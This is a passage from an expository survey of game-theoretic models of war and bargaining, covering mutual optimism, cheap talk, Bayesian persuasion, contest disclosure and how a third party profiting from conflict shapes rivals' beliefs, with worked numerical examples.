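Fey and Ramsay proved a general version for conflicts in which war requires both sides to stand firm and either side can always choose a settlement instead. They chose these conditions so that war could happen only through mutual optimism, and found that it did not happen at all. They did not claim that every crisis meets these conditions. The result also holds for some imperfect reasoners, such as leaders who take information at face value or ignore part of it. If the result applied to the swing player's flattery, each rival would see the other preparing to fight, conclude that it had overrated itself, and settle.

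In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that these conditions determine the answer in advance. If either side can always choose a settlement, it can impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war to the terms, which real states cannot do. They defended the usual model, in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights.

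The same prize and costs can show how their model works. Let the leader make the offer. It does not know whether the contest is one-sided, with the trailing side's chance at 0.1, or close, with that chance at 0.5. The trailing side knows. A generous offer of 40 is acceptable in either case and leaves the leader with 60. An offer of nothing gives the leader the whole 100 if the contest is one-sided, but leads to war if it is close, and that war is worth only 40 to the leader. If q is the leader's probability that the contest is close, the leader makes the generous offer only when q is above

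k = (p_strong − p_weak) / (p_strong − p_weak + total war costs) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

War happens if q is below two thirds and the contest really is close. Slantchev and Tarar call the leader optimistic when q is below two thirds and the trailing side optimistic when the contest is close, so war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. They also regard war as a joint act, since the leader could have offered more and the trailing side could have accepted less.

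The leader may gamble even when a safe settlement is available. Suppose q is 0.6. War would then be worth 56 to the leader on average and 40 to a trailing side that knows the contest is close. These add up to 96, so both would prefer some division to war. But offering nothing earns the leader an average of 64, more than the 60 it would keep after a generous offer. It takes the risk because it is greedy and unsure, not because the bargaining range is closed.

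Because of the threshold at two thirds, a report can change the leader's offer a great deal or not at all. The report in the earlier example raised a rival's probability of a close contest from 30 to 66 percent, just below the threshold, so the leader would still offer nothing. If the informant were trusted slightly more and raised that probability to 70 percent, the leader would offer 40.

Fey and Ramsay disputed the reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), arguing that when either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The dispute is partly about which beliefs count as optimism. The substantive question is whether war needs the consent of both sides. Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the better case on this, because an army can invade without permission. The 2007 result fits a wager or a trade more closely than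 it fits a war.

Fey and Ramsay's point about inference still limits what a deceiver can do. If a trailing side believes the contest is even and then sees the leader refuse every offer below 80, it should suspect that the leader knows something it doesn't. This inference is weaker if the leader might be bluffing. In 1904, the Russians saw Japan's repeated offers and still believed that it would not dare to attack.

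### Doubts about cost and doubts about strength

A swing player that misleads the rivals about how much a war would cost the enemy, or how much the enemy cares, creates less danger than one that misleads them about who would win. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* compares the two kinds of doubt across every bargaining procedure in which each side is free to refuse a settlement and fight. It can cover them all because of the *revelation principle*, a theorem which holds that whatever rivals can achieve in any game, they could also achieve in a simple one where each truthfully reports what it knows, so if no such simple game guarantees peace, no procedure does.

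When the rivals agree on the chance of winning and are unsure only about each other's costs, a peaceful procedure always exists. An arbitrator can propose to divide the prize in proportion to the chances, 90 to 10 in the example. Since war costs something, neither side can do better by fighting, whatever its costs are. But a procedure that always keeps the peace cannot give a more determined state better terms, because every state would then claim to be determined, and only a real risk of war could separate the determined states from the rest.

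Doubt about strength is harder to deal with because what one rival secretly knows about it changes what war is worth to the other. Fey and Ramsay found that some risk of war is unavoidable if the strongest possible versions of the two sides would together expect more from fighting than the whole prize. In the example with the uncertain leader, suppose the leader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the contest is close. War is then worth 68 to it on average, and 40 to a trailing side that knows the contest is close. Those values add up to 108, more than the prize of 100, so no mediator, sequence of offers or exchange of promises can remove the risk of war.

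If the leader's probability rises to 66 percent, war is worth only about 54 to it. The total falls to 94, and a procedure that guarantees peace becomes possible, though the single take-it-or-leave-it offer still would not guarantee it. A report that the rivals are close can make possible a peace that no negotiator could have arranged before, even if the report is false and only the leader hears it.

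Fey and Ramsay note that an outside party can also guarantee peace by subsidizing a settlement. The subsidy has to cover the shortfall, which is 8 in this example but can approach the value of the whole prize in others. A swing player that profits from the quarrel would have no reason to pay it.

Their historical examples show how doubt about a rival's resolve differs from doubt about its strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German arms but unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. A swing player that reports on how evenly matched the rivals are adds to doubt about strength, the kind Egypt and Syria had.

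### What the rivals learn by fighting

Once a war starts, the rivals can judge strength by more than reports. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, modelled a government that makes repeated offers to a rebel group while fighting it. In each period, one side may win outright or the fighting may continue. The rebels know whether they are weak or strong, but the government does not.

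If the government is unsure only about how much fighting hurts the rebels, there is hardly any war when offers can follow each other quickly. The government cannot stop itself from raising a rejected offer, so the rebels hold out and it soon offers what the toughest rebels would accept. This is the *Coase conjecture*, named after Ronald Coase's argument about a seller who cannot resist cutting prices. But if the government is unsure about the rebels' strength, the war can last for years. Raising the offer is then risky because the government may concede too much to rebels it could have beaten, much as a buyer may overpay for a used car with hidden faults.

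*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) derives a lower limit on the expected length of such a war, which holds even if the two sides can negotiate without any friction. A strong side insists on a large share, and its opponent concedes that share only after the strong side has proved itself by fighting for long enough. The limit applies if the uninformed side would rather fight to the end than begin with an offer generous enough for both the weak and the strong type to accept, a condition given in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Sjöström, 2023).

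The uncertain leader meets this condition at 30 percent, where fighting is worth 68 to it and the generous offer would leave it only 60. It does not meet the condition at 66 percent, where fighting is worth 54. In both cases, a report that the rivals are closely matched, if believed, has the same effect as a period of successful resistance.

A report can replace months of fighting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a weak trailing side has an 80 percent chance of surviving each month and a strong one has a 95 percent chance. Each month of survival then multiplies the odds that the trailing side is strong by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The leader needs nine months of this evidence to reach the two-thirds threshold for a generous offer if it starts from 30 percent, but only one month if it starts from 66 percent. A weak side has an 80 percent chance of surviving one month but only a 13 percent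 chance of surviving nine. The exact number of months means little, because the calculation borrows its threshold from a one-offer game and counts only survival as evidence. But a weak side clearly has much to gain from an informant the leader trusts.

The same arithmetic shows that fighting can make a false estimate worse before correcting it suddenly. If survival is the only evidence, a weak side looks stronger every month it holds out. After six months, the leader would put the chance that the side is strong at 84 percent, up from 66. A weak side has about a one in four chance of lasting that long. If it collapses sooner, the leader learns the truth all at once. In most wars the leader can also count prisoners and captured towns, which should bring its estimate down sooner.

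A swing player loses leverage when the rivals discover that they are less evenly matched than they thought. Help that was worth 46 to them when they thought themselves level is worth about 19 once they know that the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning. Payment in advance protects the swing player from this loss, but a subsidy or alliance that the rivals can reconsider each year does not. Demand for its help may also end abruptly. Fearon and Jin find that when neither side can bind itself to a deal it would later regret, the rivals may fight for a long time without making a serious offer and then suddenly settle. They note that both civil wars and wars between states often follow this pattern.

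A false estimate that leads straight to peace is not tested in battle, but the peace depends on the leader continuing to believe it. A leader that accepted 50 because it thought the contest was even would expect 80 from war if it learned the truth. It would then also know who had misled it, and unless something bound it to the settlement, it would have a reason to reopen the quarrel.

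## How far selective reports can move rivals who reason correctly

The false reports in the last section worked because someone believed them. A rival that knows its informant profits from a close contest should ask why it received this particular report, and discount it. How much the swing player can still gain depends on what keeps its reports honest. Economists have mainly studied three cases: the sender can say anything, can hide facts but not fake them, or has committed in advance to a known reporting rule.

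One example covers all three. Two rivals both think there is a 40 percent chance that they are level and a 60 percent chance that the leader is 4 units ahead. The contest is the logistic one, with a prize of 100 and a swing player that adds 1 unit, so leverage is 46.2 if the rivals are level and 4.1 if the leader is 4 units ahead. The rivals will fight no matter what they hear. They are *risk-neutral*, which means they care only about their average gain, and each bids up to what it expects the help to be worth. The swing player knows the real gap and wants only the highest price.

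### Talk, proof and binding rules

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it is free to make and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who privately knows a single number, such as the gap, and a receiver who acts on what the sender tells it. They found that the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. In general, the closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn.

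A seller and a buyer have opposite interests in the price. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who, like the seller, care about what the receiver does and not about the facts. Every message such a sender uses must bring it the same payoff, because otherwise it would send only the one with the highest payoff. In the example, a rival that believed "close" would pay more than one that believed "one-sided", so the swing player would say "close" every time. The rivals know this, so they ignore the word and bid 20.9, which is 0.4 × 46.2 + 0.6 × 4.1.

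Talk can still carry information if the sender profits from more than one answer. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and one is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 for the first and nothing for neither. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75 percent sure it is good. The think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is bad, so this recommendation is right exactly 75 percent of the time. The lawmaker is then indifferent and follows it only half the time. Both recommendations therefore bring the think tank an average of 1, so it gains nothing by recommending the second reform more often. If the think tank were bound to recommend this way, the lawmaker could follow every recommendation and the think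 tank would average 1.67.

A swing player that could lend either ships or soldiers might credibly tell a rival which of the two that rival needs. It can't be as credible about how evenly matched the rivals are, because it benefits only from saying they are close.

In the second case the sender can prove what it knows, and it may stay silent but cannot lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4, so that leverage is 46, 22 or 4, and everybody knows the swing player has proof. If it never revealed anything, the rivals would bid the average, 24. At a gap of 0 it therefore does better to prove the gap and collect 46. Silence would then leave only gaps of 2 and 4 possible, and the rivals would bid 13 on average, so at a gap of 2 it does better to prove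 that as well. The swing player ends up revealing the gap in every case, even though it is free to stay silent, because the rivals can now infer a gap of 4 from silence.

The argument fails if the rivals are unsure whether the swing player has any proof. Suppose that in the main example there is an 80 percent chance that it does. It proves that the contest is close when it can, and otherwise says nothing. When it says nothing, it is more often hiding proof that the contest is not close than lacking proof, so the rivals cut their probability of a close contest from 40 to 12 percent and bid about 9.

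In the third case, *commitment to a reporting rule*, the sender chooses in advance how it will turn facts into reports. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions for 30 percent of defendants. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant then has exactly a 50 percent chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only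 30 percent of all defendants are guilty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic where the law compels disclosure, where a school follows a fixed grading policy, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling patients. A swing player seldom faces such strict rules, but the commitment case sets an upper limit on what it can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication, including cheap talk and provable disclosure, can benefit the sender more.

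### Why beliefs average out

The judge can be misled in particular cases but not on average, and the reason is arithmetic. For any set of possible reports, counting silence as one of them,

sum over all reports of P(report) × P(close | report) = P(close)

Each term on the left is the probability that the contest is close and a particular report arrives. Adding the terms for all possible reports gives the prior probability that the contest is close.

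In the first section's example, the contest was really close in 27 of the 41 cases reported as close and in 3 of the other 59. That makes 30 close contests out of 100, which matches the prior of 30 percent. If the swing player said "close" more often in one-sided contests, more reports would raise the rival's estimate, but each would raise it by less.

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can result from some reporting rule. A sender can therefore choose how to spread the receiver's beliefs around the prior, but cannot shift their average.

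### The same average price under every rule

Let q be a rival's probability that the contest is close. The most it will bid is

expected leverage = 46.2 × q + 4.1 × (1 − q) = 4.1 + 42.1 × q

The price is a straight-line function of q, so the average price depends only on the average of q, which must be 0.4. The average price is therefore 20.9 under any reporting rule that the rivals understand.

If the swing player says nothing, the rivals bid 20.9 every time. If it always tells the truth, they bid 46.2 in the 40 percent of contests that are close and 4.1 in the rest, which also averages 20.9. If it says "close" in 90 percent of close contests and 20 percent of one-sided ones, the rivals hear "close" 48 percent of the time and bid 35.7. They bid 7.3 the other 52 percent of the time, so the average is still 20.9.

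This is consistent with the second section, where leverage was high when the rivals were level and low when either was well ahead. That bell shape describes how leverage changes with the real gap. A rival that is unsure of the gap has to average the leverage across the possible gaps, weighting each by its probability, so the average is linear in those probabilities.

Averaging the gaps instead can be a serious mistake. Suppose a rival knows that one side is 4 units ahead but has no idea which. Its average gap is 0 and its chance of winning is 50 percent, as in an even contest, but the swing player's help is worth only 4.1 because one unit would hardly matter whichever side is ahead. So a swing player has to persuade rational rivals that a little help would decide the result, and it gains nothing by persuading them only that either side could win.

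If the rivals take its reports as true, the swing player can say "close" every time and collect 46.2, more than double the honest average. If they believe it has the 90 and 20 percent rates just described, it can still say "close" every time and collect 35.7. In both cases, the rivals pay the excess over 20.9 because of their mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly argue that, in general, people who are systematically harmed by persuasion aimed at them are probably not fully rational.

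This limit on the average price seriously weakens the third step of the claim, that rivals who believe the report pay more. They do pay more after a report of "close", but if they understand the reporting rule, they pay less after every other report, by enough to cancel the gain.

### A fixed fee rewards exaggeration

The limit depends on rivals paying their full expected leverage. Suppose instead that custom or law fixes the fee at 30. A rival then pays only if its expected leverage is at least 30, which means it must think the probability of a close contest is at least 61.5 percent. The swing player now cares only whether the rival reaches that threshold, as the prosecutor cares only whether the judge reaches 50 percent.

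If the swing player says nothing, the rival puts the chance of a close contest at 40 percent and pays nothing. If the swing player always tells the truth, the rival pays 30 in the 40 percent of contests that are close, an average of 12 across all contests. The swing player earns the most by saying "close" in every close contest and in about 42 percent of one-sided ones. The rival then hears "close" 65 percent of the time. Each time, it raises its estimate to 61.5 percent, just high enough for it to pay 30, so the swing player averages 19.5.

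This exaggeration eliminates the rival's entire gain. When reports are fully truthful, the rival pays 30 for help worth 46.2, gaining 16.2 in every close contest. Under the best rule, it still pays 30 but correctly expects the help to be worth only 30.

Even so, 19.5 is less than the 20.9 that free bidding would bring in. The difference of 1.4 is the value of help in the contests that the swing player reports as one-sided, where the rival would pay 4.1 but not the fixed fee of 30. Exaggeration only recovers income that the fixed fee had blocked. If the swing player could set its own fee, it could charge 20.9 without reporting anything.

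The size of the fee also matters. At a fee of 20, a rival that has heard nothing would already pay, so the swing player earns 20 every time by staying silent but averages only 8 by reporting the full truth.

The same kind of threshold appears when the rivals bargain with each other. The uncertain leader in the last section would offer 40 only if the probability that the contest was close reached two thirds, so from a prior of 30 percent it offered nothing and risked war. Suppose the swing player works for the trailing side, and says "close" whenever that is true and in 21 percent of one-sided contests. The leader then hears "close" 45 percent of the time, which raises its probability to exactly two thirds, and it offers 40. The rest of the time it knows the trailing side is weak and offers nothing, which the trailing side accepts. There is no war, though a weak trailing side sometimes gets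 40. The leader averages 82, the same as with no reports, while the trailing side's average rises from 12 to 18. The trailing side therefore gains all 6 saved by avoiding war, and could pay the swing player up to that amount for its reports.

### When truth or silence pays best

A different way of paying can make honesty the most profitable policy. Suppose a rival loses 30 by dealing with the swing player, perhaps because the alliance would offend its other friends, and bids its expected leverage minus this loss, or nothing if the loss is larger. If the swing player always reports truthfully, the rival bids 16.2 in close contests and nothing in the others, an average of 6.5. Silence earns nothing, because expected leverage is then only 20.9. The 42 percent rule also earns nothing, because it never raises expected leverage above 30. Every false report of "close" makes the true ones less convincing,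 and the swing player earns a bid only when the rival is convinced enough to expect leverage above 30.

The swing player does best by staying silent if the rival has a limited budget. A rival that can pay at most 25 would pay 20.9 if it heard nothing. If it always heard the full truth, it would pay 25 in close contests and 4.1 in the others, an average of 12.4.

| What the rival pays | Silence | Full truth | Best rule |
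|---|---|---|---|
| Its full expected leverage | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| A fixed fee of 30, if leverage reaches 30 | 0 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Leverage minus a cost of 30 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Its leverage, up to a budget of 25 | 20.9 | 12.4 | 20.9 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best rule depends on the shape of the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. If the payoff is a straight line, all rules earn the sender the same. If it curves upwards, full truth is best, and if it curves downwards, silence is best. For other shapes, one can graph the payoff and stretch a string over the top. The height of the string at the prior is the most the sender can earn, and the points where the string touches the graph are the beliefs that the best rule produces. With the fixed fee, the string runs from certainty that the contest is one-sided to a probability of 61.5 percent that it is close.

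### Doing without a binding promise

The 42 percent rule is hard to trust. In a one-sided contest, the swing player would have to say "one-sided" 58 percent of the time and lose the fee it could have earned by saying "close". No single report would reveal that it had cheated. Without a binding promise, it would say "close" every time, the rivals would still put the chance of a close contest at 40 percent, and its income would fall from 19.5 to nothing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from exceptional cases, a binding promise is valuable to a sender that does not care about the facts themselves exactly when the best rule chooses reports at random.

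Evidence can sometimes replace the promise. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender that designs its own tests in private and shows only the results it likes. It cannot forge a result, but the receiver does not know how many tests it has run. Arieli and Stewart proved that such a sender can still earn as much as one with a binding rule if two conditions hold. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some reasonable response that is bad enough for the sender to deter it from running other tests. A sender that cares only about its price meets the second condition automatically.

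Suppose the fee is 30 and the rivals know that the swing player can run two independent tests. Each test always shows "close" when the contest is close, and wrongly shows "close" in 24 percent of one-sided contests. The swing player runs both tests and shows the rivals one "close" result if it gets any. At least one test will be wrong in 42 percent of one-sided contests, so the swing player's average income is again 19.5. A rival that took the result on its own would raise its probability that the contest is close from 40 to 74 percent. A rival that allows for the hidden test would raise it only to 61.5 percent, which is just enough to make it pay the fee.

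This is only one possible equilibrium, and it relies on the rivals being deeply suspicious of any unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart note that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei studied a similar model with stricter limits on such suspicion and found conditions under which the sender does worse.

A vague but true statement can be just as effective. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. If the swing player always proved the exact gap, a rival would pay the fee of 30 only at gaps up to about 1.5. If the swing player proves only that the gap is below 3, whenever that is true, expected leverage is about 30 and the rival pays each time. The swing player then collects its fee about twice as often, and a rival facing a real gap of 2.5 pays 30 for help worth 15. The rule involves no random choice. It also needs no binding promise, because the swing player could not prove the claim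 at gaps above 3 and would gain nothing by being more exact at smaller gaps. Arieli and Stewart report that Titova and Zhang (2025) proved a general version of this result for senders that, like this one, cannot choose what evidence exists.

### Telling each rival something different

The averaging limit still applies to private reports if both rivals know that the swing player makes them. Each rival's beliefs must still average to its prior. Whatever each has heard, the winner of the auction will not knowingly pay more than it expects the help to be worth, and the help is worth an average of 20.9 over many contests. The private flattery in the last section earned more than that only because each rival took it at face value.

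Secrecy may even lower the price. Suppose the rivals submit sealed bids and only one of them has heard the truth. The uninformed rival should worry that it will win mainly when the informed rival has bid very little, which is when the help is worth only 4.1. It therefore bids cautiously, so in a close contest the informed rival can win the help for much less than 46.2. A public report would have informed both rivals and raised the price to the full 46.2.

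Kamenica and Gentzkow's method covers several receivers if they all see the same report, or if they see different reports but do not care what the others do. It does not cover private reports to bidders in an auction, because a bidder's best bid depends on both its own estimate and how much it thinks the others know.

### Rivals who start from different beliefs

The averaging rule applies to a party's expectation of its own future beliefs. But a party can expect the beliefs of someone with a different prior to move in a particular direction. Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that if two people have different priors but agree on how reports arise, each expects a more informative report to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior.

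Suppose the rivals still put the chance of a close contest at 40 percent, but the swing player puts it at 60. The swing player then expects to earn an average of 29.4 by revealing the full truth and 20.9 by saying nothing. It expects to earn 24.9 from the report with 90 and 20 percent rates, because that report would correct only part of what it sees as the rivals' mistake. If it puts the chance at 20 percent instead, it expects to earn 12.5 by revealing the full truth and does better to say nothing. So a swing player should want the rivals to know more if it thinks they underrate closeness, and should keep quiet if it thinks they overrate it.

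Two over-confident enemies might both welcome an honest informant, since each expects the facts to change the other's mind. Kartik and colleagues cite an earlier result that a report cannot move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if they agree on how the report was produced. A public report can therefore raise the confidence of the leader or the trailing side, but not both, unless they disagree about how much to trust the source.

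If there are more than two possible gaps, different priors give the sender more opportunities. According to Kartik and colleagues, *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) finds that when priors differ, some report will usually benefit a sender who would do best to stay silent if everybody shared a prior.

### Reports that change how hard the rivals try

So far, the rivals' strengths have been fixed, and a report could change only their bids. A report can also change how much effort they put into the contest, which matters to a third party that sells them arms or lends them money. Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, asked what an organiser should reveal if it wants the greatest total effort. In their model, everybody knows how much contestant A values the prize, but only contestant B knows how much B values it. Each side's chance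 of winning is its share of the total effort. The organiser commits in advance to a rule for what it will report publicly about B.

If B's value can be only high or low, the organiser's best rule is always either to reveal it or to say nothing. Revealing it is best if A's value is above the square root of the product of B's two possible values, and silence is best if A's value is below that. For example, if B's value is 1 or 4 with equal chances, the dividing line is 2. When A's value is 3, total effort is 1.23 if the organiser reveals B's value and 1.17 if it says nothing. When A's value is 1, the totals are 0.65 and 0.69. Zhang and Zhou explain that a more balanced contest draws more effort. A weak A tries harder against an opponent it believes to be average than against one it knows to be strong, so the organiser does better to hide B's strength.

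When B has three or more possible values, a partial report can produce more total effort than either silence or full truth. In an example from the 2014 version of *Information Disclosure in Contests*, A's value is 2.5 and B's is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 9. The organiser sends one report when B's value is 1 and another when it is 4. When B's value is 9, the organiser sends the first report about two thirds of the time and the second otherwise. Total effort is 1.45, compared with 1.43 under silence and 1.40 under full truth. The differences are small in all of these examples, which suggests that an organiser has only modest power over the effort of rational contestants.

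Partial reports do better when a weak contestant might give up. *Partial Information Disclosure in a Contest* (Clark and Kundu, 2021) extends the model to cases in which B makes no effort if its value is low. In its example, A values the prize at 16, and B values it at either 4 (strong) or 1 (weak), with a 30 percent chance of 4. Effort is 1.49 if the organiser reports nothing and 1.62 if it always reports the truth. The organiser can raise effort to 1.72 by reporting B as strong whenever B is strong and two sevenths of the time when B is weak. After such a report, A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is strong, and works harder than it would against an opponent it knew to be weak. This is the same kind of exaggeration as the 42 percent rule, and it too depends on a binding promise.

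Contests in which the greater effort always wins give the organiser more scope to raise effort. Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018), in *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests*, studied two contestants who each know only their own value for the prize. They found that a well-chosen public report draws more effort than silence for almost every prior. If the two values tend to be high or low together to the right degree, the contestants spend the prize's full value to the winner on effort, and neither gains anything on average. They considered only public reports because Kuang had already shown that private ones are ineffective in a two-player contest of this kind.

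## How a third party can keep both sides fighting

A third party that earns money only while a fight continues, such as an arms dealer who supplies both sides, has to stop the weaker side from giving up. An organiser that wants rivals to try hard has the same problem. In *Fomenting conflict*, Szydlowski (2024) worked out what such a third party should tell two rivals about which of them is stronger. His own examples include a dictator who divides the opposition and an employer who sets groups of workers against each other.

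His model is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side pays to continue and the first to quit loses. It has these parts:

- Two players each pay a running cost for as long as they stay in. If one quits, the other gets the whole prize.
- If neither quits, a decisive moment eventually arrives at random, and the stronger player wins. Neither player knows which of them that is.
- Both players see the same outside news, a noisy signal that drifts upwards if player 1 is the stronger and has no trend if player 2 is.
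- A sender knows who is stronger. It can prove this publicly or stay silent, but it cannot fake a proof. It earns a steady income until the fight ends, and does not care who wins.

At any moment the players share one belief, the probability p that player 1 is the stronger. Player 1 quits when p falls too low and player 2 quits when it rises too high. A player's expected gain from staying in a little longer is

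(rate at which the decisive moment arrives) × (its chance of being the stronger) − (its running cost)

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the decisive moment comes after a year on average, and each player pays 40 a year to keep fighting. A player then covers its costs on average if it has at least a 40 percent chance of being the stronger. It will keep fighting at somewhat lower odds, because later news may favor it or the other player may quit.

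### Revealing the truth half the time

Suppose player 2 quits when p is above 0.8, and the news has raised p to 0.9. The fight ends at once if the sender does nothing, and also if it reveals who is stronger, because the weaker player then has no reason to keep fighting. The sender's best policy is to prove that player 1 is stronger in five ninths of the cases where that is true, and to stay silent otherwise.

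Player 1 is stronger in 90 of 100 such situations. The sender proves this in 50 of the 90, and player 2 quits. In the remaining 50 situations, player 1 is stronger in 40 and player 2 in 10. The players know the rule, so when they hear nothing they lower p to 40/50, or 0.8, and player 2 stays in. The sender has therefore given the fight an even chance of continuing when it was otherwise certain to end. The two resulting beliefs, 1 and 0.8, average to the original 0.9, as they must when the players reason correctly.

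For any p above player 2's quitting point, the general rule is

P(reveal) = (p − quitting point) / (1 − quitting point)

Once p is at 0.8, the sender needs to disclose very little at a time. If news would push p up to 0.81, the sender reveals the truth with only 5 percent probability, and silence brings p back to 0.8. Szydlowski calls this "pipetting". At the other end, where player 1 is about to quit, the sender sometimes proves that player 2 is stronger, so silence becomes good news for player 1. He calls the alternation between these two tactics "shifting rhetoric", and opens the paper with Umberto Eco's remark that followers must see their enemies as "at the same time too strong and too weak".

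Between the two quitting points, the sender says nothing because both players are already willing to fight. It never tries to make them look equal. At 0.8, player 1 is a four-to-one favourite, but the match is close enough to keep both players fighting.

Outside news makes the sender act repeatedly. Without it, the sender would make one disclosure at the start, and the fight would then either end immediately or continue to its natural end.

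The players know the sender profits from their fight, but they can still believe it because its proofs are genuine and they can work out what its silence means. They also have to trust that it follows the rule. Szydlowski says the sender lacks commitment, meaning that it cannot promise today what it will disclose later. The players still observe the rule in force at each moment, and the sender keeps to it. If the sender knew player 1 was stronger and could choose freely, it would never prove it, since the proof would end its income. The players would then learn nothing from its silence, p would stay at 0.9, and player 2 would quit.

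### How keeping one side in discourages the other

News that persuades player 2 to stay takes a victory away from player 1. If the sender disclosed nothing, player 1 would win the whole prize as soon as p reached player 2's quitting point, but the sender's news usually prolongs the fight. Player 1 expects this from the beginning, so staying in is worth less to it at every earlier stage, and it gives up sooner when the news is bad. The same happens to player 2. Szydlowski proves that, holding fixed when the other player quits, pipetting gives each player the lowest value possible under any disclosure policy.

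His equations give the size of the effect in the example, if the players do not discount later payoffs and the noise in the news (σ in his notation) is 0.76.

| | Sender stays silent | Sender pipettes |
|---|---|---|
| Values of p at which a player quits | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Player 1's value when player 2 is on the point of quitting | 100 | 60 |
| Each player's value when p is 0.5 | 27 | 19 |
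| Average length of the fight, starting from 0.5 | 6.9 months | 9.2 months |

The players quit a little sooner, but the sender loses only about a week of fighting. If the players had kept quitting at 0.18 and 0.82, the fight would have lasted 9.4 months on average.

Szydlowski argues that the effect can be large enough to put the sender in a "disclosure trap", where the fight ends sooner than under silence. His condition is that the range of beliefs at which both players stay in must shrink far enough. However, the payoffs in his 2023 draft seem to rule this out. One player always gets the prize, so together they expect 100 minus 80 for each year of fighting. If the fight were shorter than under silence, their combined payoff would be higher, and since their positions are symmetric, each would be better off when p is 0.5. But they quit sooner only because staying in is worth less to each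 of them, which contradicts this. In the example, their combined value falls from 54 to 39, and the difference is exactly what the extra 2.3 months cost them. The argument also holds with discounting, provided the sender and the players discount at the same rate.

The prospect of disclosure can still hurt the sender by preventing the fight from starting. Suppose each player must first spend 25 to raise an army. Fighting is worth 27 to a player that expects the sender to stay silent, so it will pay, but only 19 to one that expects pipetting. A player that expects both pipetting and a rival who will fight therefore does better to concede at the start, and the sender earns nothing. Promising silence would not solve the problem, because the sender will want to speak once p reaches a quitting point.

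### A sender that can make promises

A sender that can commit to future disclosures does better to save them as a reward. Szydlowski looked for the best policy among symmetric policies in which the sender says nothing until p reaches one of two limits, then makes a disclosure that is certain to end the fight.

For example, suppose player 1 is about to give up at p = 0.16. In 80 percent of such situations, the sender proves that player 2 is stronger, and player 1 quits. In the other 20 percent, the sender stays silent, which raises p to 0.8, and player 2 quits because the sender threatens to follow up with whatever disclosures would be worst for it. Player 1 therefore has a 20 percent chance of winning outright at the point where it would otherwise have quit, which gives it a reason to fight on until then. Full disclosure at that point would give it only a 16 percent chance. The extra four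 percentage points come at player 2's expense, but they do more to keep player 1 in than to drive player 2 out, because player 2 is far from quitting when p is low.

This policy works only if the sender's promise is binding. When the time came to keep it, the sender would prefer to pipette and keep the fight going, and players who foresaw this would not wait for the reward.

### A sender with a favourite

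If the sender instead wants player 1 to win and gains nothing from the fighting itself, its disclosures end the conflict at once, with or without commitment.

If it can commit, it uses a noisy disclosure like the prosecutor's investigation in the previous section. Suppose p, the probability that player 1 is stronger, starts at 0.5, and player 2 is willing to quit at 0.8. The disclosure proves that player 2 is stronger in three quarters of the cases where that is true. In all other cases there is silence, which raises p to 0.8, and player 2 quits. Player 1 therefore wins 62.5 percent of the time, although it is stronger only half the time.

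Without commitment, the sender has to reveal the whole truth immediately, and player 1 wins only 50 percent of the time. This is because player 2 would no longer quit at 0.8. It could wait a moment, hoping p would slip to, say, 0.79. The sender would then make another disclosure to bring p back up, which might reveal that player 2 is stronger and win it the prize. Player 2 would gain by waiting at any quitting point below certainty, so it gives up only when it knows it will lose.

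A supplier that profits from fighting therefore benefits from a long fight, but one that only wants its friend to win does not. Many real suppliers have both motives. An arms dealer may also have a favourite customer, and it is unclear from Szydlowski's two cases what such a dealer would do.

### When a small difference is enough to end the fight

The players in Szydlowski's model keep fighting across a wide range of beliefs because force will eventually decide the contest. But many contests, such as strikes and standoffs, can end only when one side gives in, so continuing is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to give in soon.

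Myatt (2025) studied contests of this kind in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*. Each player knows how much it values the prize, but its rival knows only a probability distribution for that value, which Myatt calls the player's perceived strength. If there is a deadline, after which the prize is awarded at random, the game has a single equilibrium, in which even a small difference in perceived strength makes the player that seems weaker concede quickly. As the deadline moves further away, the concession becomes immediate.

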